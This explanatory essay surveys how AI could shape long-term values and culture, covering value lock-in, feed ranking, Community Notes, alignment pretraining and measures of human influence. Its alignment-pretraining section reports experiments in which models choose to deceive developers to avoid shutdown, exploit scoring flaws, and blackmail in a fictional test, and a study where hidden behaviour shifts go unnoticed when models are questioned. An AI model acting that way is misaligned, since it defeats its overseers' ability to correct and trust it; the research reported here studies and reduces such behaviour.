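Strong selection and uncorrected drift both depend on values continuing to change. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, among others, think AGI could make it possible to fix a set of values for an extremely long time, which is often called *value lock-in*. Human institutions change as their members die and successors reinterpret the rules, but a digital mind could store an exact record of its goals, keep copies in many places and compare them to find errors.

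Suppose a value has a 0.1% chance of changing each time one generation of systems passes it to the next. After 1,000 generations, the chance that it has never changed is only 37%. But if each generation keeps three copies that fail independently, and corrects any copy that disagrees with the other two, the chance of a change in each generation falls to about 3 in a million. The value then has a 99.7% chance of surviving all 1,000 generations.

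Even if AI systems copy values accurately, a later system must still decide what "freedom" means in situations that nobody foresaw, and it must also defeat outside rivals. Lock-in of values is therefore most plausible if one institution, or an alliance that agrees on its aims, holds enough power to stop everyone else.

Competition could continue if keeping values fixed takes many resources. A lineage of AI systems that carefully checks every new design will upgrade more slowly than one that accepts whatever works. If the checks used a tenth of its income, it would lose ground as fast as the civilisation that spent a tenth on leisure. A careful lineage could again copy its rivals and postpone its own goals, but it can't skip the checks without risking those goals. A lineage that never checks may soon have successors that share nothing with it. Selection might therefore favour values that change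 somewhat, by an amount that depends on circumstances. Competition could also continue under a world government, because its departments and systems would compete internally.

William MacAskill worries less about extinction than about a future that falls far short of what is possible. In an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures*, he describes a view close to his own, that humanity has a more than 80% chance of surviving this century but that the future would then be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, making survival certain would raise the expected value of the future by a quarter, while raising its quality from 10% to 20% would double it. These estimates are a strong reason not to fix values early, although nobody can confidently measure "the best feasible future".

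Future of Life Institute's *We're Not Ready for AGI with Will MacAskill* treats path dependence as a separate topic. Path dependence means that early choices affect later ones without completely determining them. English, for example, keeps traces of events from a thousand years ago but still changes every decade. If competition continues, people may influence the far future in a similar way.

### How a culture could reach an end state

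*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) sorts possible futures by how well cultures preserve themselves and how easily people and ideas move between them.

| | Borders mostly closed | Borders fairly open |
|---|---|---|
| **Cultures preserve themselves** | Many cultures that nobody can leave | Many distinct cultures, with freedom to move between them |
| **Cultures fail to preserve themselves** | Isolated groups stagnate without a clear identity | One culture spreads everywhere |

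Ramsahoye prefers many cultures with freedom to move, and adds that borders must still give some protection against hostile takeover. The grid is useful, but it averages over a whole civilisation, which can hide how individual cultures fare. A culture that spreads everywhere, for example, has preserved itself extremely well.

An invented story shows how people might move between these futures by reasonable steps. In 2032 an island of 50,000 people gets cheap AI translation and AI tutors trained mostly on English. Its children can enjoy any foreign film or game, and by 2040 teenagers speak the island's language only to their grandparents. The council trains a new tutor on local books and recordings, and offers every household a filter for foreign material. The language recovers, and most adults are delighted.

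The filter learns from complaints, and islanders complain most about what is unfamiliar, so by 2050 it also hides arguments for other ways of life. Nobody on the council asked for this. Young people are free to leave, but few apply because they know little about anywhere else. In 2060 a survey finds that 90% of islanders approve of the filter. They have avoided the single world culture they feared, but hardly anyone leaves the island. The survey measures present approval, but the filter has removed much of what people would need for informed reflection.

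### Where the predictions differ

The positions disagree about how varied the future will be, how long its values will last, and whether people would approve of them.

| Outcome | Diversity | Stability | Human endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth-only values win | Methods may vary, but aims become alike | The aim of growth lasts while everything else changes | Unlikely on reflection, unless people value growth itself |
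| Competition rewards cooperation | High, because rare strategies can gain | Lasts while agents need one another | Possible if cooperation includes people |
| Norms drift | Low where cultures copy one another | Low, until selection becomes strong again | Present approval may stay high as values change |
| Values are locked in | Fixed by the original choice | Very high | Depends on whose values win, and later people can't revise them |
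| Competition continues with partly stable values | Moderate to high | Traces of early values last, but none is safe | Uncertain, with some chance to correct mistakes |

Some of these outcomes could follow one another. Norms might drift for a century before digital minds bring back strong selection, and the winner of that competition might then lock in its values. How much people could still influence would depend on how early they acted.

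Carlsmith and Millidge both expect competition to preserve values that help their holders compete, but they disagree about how many human values give that advantage. Curiosity probably has a good chance of surviving, because any competitor has to learn, but care for those who can offer nothing in return is much less likely to survive. A civilisation of AI systems might keep promises, explore the universe and form alliances that we would recognise as friendship, and still exclude people.

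## What could keep cultural selection responsive to people?

The competition that Carlsmith and Millidge describe may be centuries away, but companies and governments can already change how ideas spread. They can alter what feeds promote, which texts AI models learn from, how many different models people use, and who has a say in these decisions. Researchers have tested some of these remedies on thousands of people, but others have only been proposed.

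### Ranking by what people say they want

Many platforms already add predicted survey answers to the ranking score, and they could give those answers more weight. In the earlier example, a joke scored 0.235 and a provocative political post scored 0.58 because replies counted heavily. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the user would ask for more posts like the joke, and a 30% chance for the political post. The joke would rank first if the predicted answer had a weight above 1.15, which is the score gap of 0.345 divided by the 0.3 difference in probability.

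Such a ranking would still spread some hostility, since the feed built from stated preferences in the Twitter audit kept about as many attacks on the other side. A quick rating may also differ from a considered preference. Someone can ask for more about a scandal and later regret spending an hour on it. The platform could ask again a week later, but the few people who answer may have unusual tastes.

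### Approval from both sides

*Bridging* systems promote what people who usually disagree both approve of. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write notes correcting misleading posts and rate one another's notes. The software fits each rating with

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

where μ is the overall average, i_u is how generous the rater is, and f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. What remains is i_n, the note's appeal to people of any viewpoint, and X decides whether to show the note mainly on that basis.

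Suppose that 80 of 100 raters are on the left and 20 are on the right. One note pleases 90% of the left and 10% of the right, and another pleases 65% of each side. The first wins a simple vote by 74% to 65%. If both sides count equally, which removes the effect of viewpoint, the second wins by 65% to 50%.

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimates that after a note appears, a post gets 46.1% fewer reposts and 13.5% fewer views than it otherwise would. The post's total falls by much less because notes arrive late. For example, if a post gets 80% of its reposts before the note, a 46.1% cut in the rest lowers the total by about 9%. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes a study in which notes took an average of 24 hours to appear, although nearly all misleading posts had a reply debunking them within two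 hours.

Other estimates of the notes' effect vary widely. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) cites a 2022 study on the platform itself in which notes cut reposts by up to 34%. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that one team first found 61% less spread and later found no effect on engagement. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) reports that users are more likely to delete their posts after receiving notes, but that readers reply more angrily and some corrected accounts gain followers.

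Bridging can't correct a mistake that both sides share. It also does little where the sides agree on nothing, even if the evidence for one side is strong. A small community outside the main political divide may have hardly any influence on the result.

The largest field test of alternative rankings, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), used a browser extension to alter whole feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for 9,386 Americans, for up to six months around the 2024 election. It compared five new rankings with the platforms' own. On average, the new rankings reduced the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. That is similar to the two-degree changes in the feed-reranking experiment described earlier, though that experiment measured only warmth towards the other party.

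The effect was small, at 0.027 standard deviations on the main index of polarisation, and polarisation was one of ten main outcomes. If the outcomes were independent and the rankings did nothing, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one result below the usual 5% significance threshold. But all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

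Two of the five rankings had statistically significant effects individually. One promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts while demoting insults and outrage, and the other added news from reliable sources. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, but its effect was not significant. This ranking was the most similar to Community Notes, although it used predicted approval instead of votes. None of the rankings ordered posts by users' stated preferences.

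Across all five rankings, participants reported slightly worse experiences, mainly because of the added news and a ranking that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by less than half a minute a day, while time on X rose by about a third of a minute. A platform could therefore adopt such a ranking without losing much business. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, because people who write posts would adapt. They might also learn to add a touching story to every attack, and a classifier that rewards compassion could then promote the attacks.

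### Teaching models with good examples

According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Jacob Steinhardt of the AI research organisation Transluce used the first post-AGI workshop to propose flooding the internet with high-quality examples of AI systems acting on good values, so that future models would learn from them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute reports that he compared this to telling children moral fables.

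In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different text. They gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one acceptable and one harmful but tempting, such as deceiving developers to avoid a shutdown. The table shows how often each model picked the harmful action. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text and described situations like those in the first set of scenarios, but not the second.

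| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The second column shows that the models had learned more than the answers to particular questions. Good examples also helped more than filtering, perhaps because the filtered models had read almost nothing about how an AI should act in such situations. After the usual further training and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model that had read about bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one after that training. Tice and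 colleagues trained each model only once and tested it on choosing between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

Other tests also found that models pick up behavior from training documents about AI. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which a model more often exploited flaws in how its work was scored after training on documents claiming that language models often do this, and did so less often after training on documents claiming the opposite. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a Claude model on stories about admirable AI systems and documents about the principles Anthropic wants it to follow. Its rate of blackmail in a fictional test fell from 65% to 19%. All the researchers worked with Anthropic, so an independent replication would be useful.

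Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that such lessons can be fragile. They trained models on invented documents about dispatchers who assign crews to trading ships, either by the rules of a charter or for the highest profit. They then trained the models on 8,192 decisions in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, a model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the training decisions with ones that favoured profit over the charter cut this to 13%, though in conversation the model endorsed the charter about as often as before. So asking a model about its values may not reveal that its behaviour has changed.

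The 164 decisions were only 2% of the total, but the other 98% fitted either motive, so they did not push the model towards the charter. Something similar could happen when developers train chatbots on users' approval. Honest answers usually please people, so most examples would fit both honesty and flattery. The few where the two conflict might outweigh many uplifting stories.

Documents explaining a set of principles work best when followed by training on conversations that apply them. Anthropic reports that this combination cut misconduct from 68% to 5% in one open model and from 54% to 7% in another, far more than either step did alone.

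These results support Steinhardt's idea about what models learn more strongly than they support his method of posting examples online. Tice and colleagues put the documents straight into the training data. People who post examples online can't be sure that developers will collect them, and they would need 150 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to make up 1% of a 15-trillion-token training set. A developer needs far fewer, because half a billion tokens of good examples at the very end of the models' initial training worked almost as well as about ten times as many spread throughout.

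### Limiting how personas persist

In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas suggests filtering the writings of spiral personas from training data. This would block one way the personas might spread, but users could still share prompts. A filter for spirals and alchemical symbols would also miss the harder-to-spot versions he predicted, and a broader filter might remove articles that warn about such personas.

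His other suggestion is to limit chatbots' memory and how readily they adopt characters that users define. If a persona carries over from one chat to the next 90% of the time, it lasts ten chats on average, compared with two at 50%. ChatGPT's memory feature came too late to have started the burst of cases, but it may have helped personas last. Users could get around a limit by pasting a persona's text into each new chat.

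Limits on memory would also affect people who use it for ordinary reasons, such as not having to explain an illness every time. Douglas proposes no test of such limits, but a company could give randomly chosen users a shorter memory and compare how often personas reappear for them and for other users. He worries that some remedies could do more harm than the problem itself, and thinks that training models to deny having any persona would mostly fail and might backfire. He would prefer to make personas that are good for their users more likely to survive, though he admits that they may be hard to tell from personas that only seem good.

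### Keeping people and models different

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* models how reliance on AI could slow the growth of human skill. In the model, some people use AI as a *complement*, asking for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves. Others use it as a *substitute* and let it do most of the work. Everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person in their group, but learners typically fall short, and their results vary. AI reduces both the typical shortfall and the variation, and substitution reduces them more than complementary use does.

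Progress depends on the rare learner who surpasses the expert. With *N* learners, the highest skill in the group changes in each generation by an average of

β·(ln N + 0.577) − α

The table uses the paper's first set of assumptions about AI, with invented starting values of α = 4, β = 1 and 1,000 learners.

| Use of AI | α | β | Average learner's distance below the expert | Rise in the highest skill per generation |
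|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Complement | 3.2 | 0.95 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Substitute | 2 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Each person gains most from using AI as a substitute, but a group that relies on this progresses less than half as fast as one that uses AI as a complement. In the paper's simulations, people copy the AI habits of those who are more skilled, so substitution takes over when everyone mixes freely. If people mostly copy members of their own group, those who use AI as a complement have time to build a lead, and then other groups copy them. In one simulation this worked when 85% of encounters were within the group, but across a wider set of runs it took more than 90%.

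The paper assumes the effects of AI on α and β rather than estimating them from data. The result also depends on the kind of skill. If α in the example were above about 11, the highest skill would decline under both uses of AI, and substitution would slow the decline. Few people who learn online have nine in ten of their encounters within one group, and borders strong enough to keep encounters that local could also keep out good ideas, as the filter did in the story of the island.

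The paper also recommends training a wider variety of AI models on different data. Its simulations contain only one AI system, so they don't test this advice. Evidence on model collapse somewhat supports variety, but adding models helps little if most people use the same one. With ten equally popular models, two random users have a 10% chance of using the same one. If one model has 80% of users and the other nine split the rest evenly, that chance is 64%.

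### Measuring human influence on culture

Sahoo proposes institutions to prevent "memetic capture", the unnoticed loss of human influence over culture. His framework comes from a workshop paper and is untested. It starts from an index of human influence, which is a weighted average of four numbers between 0 and 1.

| Part of the index | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Production | Share of people's attention that goes to works made mainly by humans |
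| Selection | Share of decisions about what audiences see that involve meaningful human oversight |
| Participation | Share of social time that people spend with other people and not with AI |
| Diversity | Variety of AI-made culture compared with human-made culture |

Sahoo proposes that citizen assemblies set the weights. Their members would be drawn by lot, with guaranteed places for groups such as linguistic minorities, and regulators would have to follow the assemblies' decisions. New kinds of cultural AI would need approval before release. For an AI companion, an assembly might forbid designs that exploit loneliness, or require the company to refer very dependent users to a human.

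Participation is probably the easiest part to measure, using surveys and phone records, though collecting the records would be intrusive. An hour with an AI language tutor would lower the participation score even if it helped someone talk to their neighbours. Production is harder to measure because regulators would have to decide whether a song written by a person and arranged by an AI was mostly made by a human. The selection score requires people to overrule the software at some minimum rate, so a company could raise it with pointless corrections, while a ranking that faithfully followed users' considered wishes could score zero because they had no reason to overrule it.

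Sahoo measures diversity by entropy, −Σ p·ln p, where *p* is each category's share of the works. If human works divide equally among four styles, their entropy is 1.39. If AI works divide 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, their entropy is 0.94, and the score is the ratio of the two, 0.68. Splitting one style into several would change the score. If people imitated AI until human works divided the same way, the score would rise to 1 even though culture had become less varied. Sahoo recognises that the human baseline could shift and would have the assemblies reset it.

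If any part of the index fell by more than a set amount within a year, it would trigger a review. With a five-point threshold, a part that fell four points a year would drop from 90 to 50 in a decade without triggering one, even though Sahoo fears gradual loss most. He offers a proof that harm can't spread undetected for long, but it assumes accurate measurement, which is the hardest thing to achieve.

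The assemblies are easier to imagine because similar ones have existed. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 members chosen to reflect the population, recommended in 2017 ending the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and voters agreed the next year. But that assembly only gave advice, and its question was a familiar one. Sahoo's assemblies would make binding decisions about products nobody had yet used, and he acknowledges that organised interests could capture them.

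### Who gets to steer?

Anyone with the power to protect a culture can also use that power to control it. Tice and colleagues warn that people with bad aims could use their method to give models bad values. If new cultural AI systems needed government approval, a government could reject one that writes satire about its ministers. Even Stray and colleagues' rankings required someone to decide what counts as a constructive post. Two of the rankings used software from Google's Jigsaw unit, which helped fund those parts of the study.

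Companies already choose the weights in a ranking and the text in a training set, so leaving culture alone would not avoid the problem. The remedies differ in how much freedom they give whoever is in charge. Community Notes applies one formula to every note, so X can't easily suppress a single opinion without changing a rule it publishes. Officials who approve new products would have much more room for favouritism. A developer who adds documents near the end of training has the most freedom, since outsiders may never see them. Publishing the documents would at least let others object, and offering users several rankings would let them leave one they distrust.

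### Can people who have already changed steer well?

Remedies that rely on people's wishes may fail if AI has already changed those wishes. Suppose people want 10% of their feed to be hostile, and the ranking always shows them two percentage points more hostile content than they want. If their tastes move a tenth of the way towards the feed each month, they will want 30% after 100 months. People surveyed at any point would say the feed was only two points too hostile, so their answers would not reveal how far their tastes had moved.

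The platform could limit this by basing a share *m* of the ranking on what people wanted at the start. The hostility they want would then level off at 10 + 2/*m* per cent, which is 14% if *m* is one half and 30% if it is one tenth. But like any rule that favours older preferences, this would also hold back changes for the better.

Sahoo's assemblies would decide before release, but this helps mainly at first, because members of later assemblies would have grown up with earlier systems. He accepts that a community might knowingly choose more AI influence, and would respect that choice while keeping the means to reverse it. To reverse it wisely, people need a comparison group. A platform could keep a few thousand volunteers on an older ranking for years and publish how their views came to differ from everyone else's. The comparison would be imperfect, because the volunteers would still read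 posts written for the new ranking.
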